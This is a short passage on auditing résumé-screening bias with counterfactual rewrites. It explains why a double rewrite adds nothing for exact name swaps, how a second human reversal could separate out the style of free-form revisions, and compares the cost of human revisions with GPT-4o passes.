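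Rewriting twice is pointless for exact swaps, because reversing a name swap restores the original résumé and RATE then gives the same result as a single comparison. A second rewrite could help when people revise text freely, because their revisions have a style of their own, and comparing them with the originals also measures the effect of that style. A second worker who had not seen the original could reverse the first worker's edit, and the auditor would then compare the two revised texts. At the 65 cents Kaushik paid per revision, this would cost $1.30 per review, about 500 times as much as two passes by GPT-4o.
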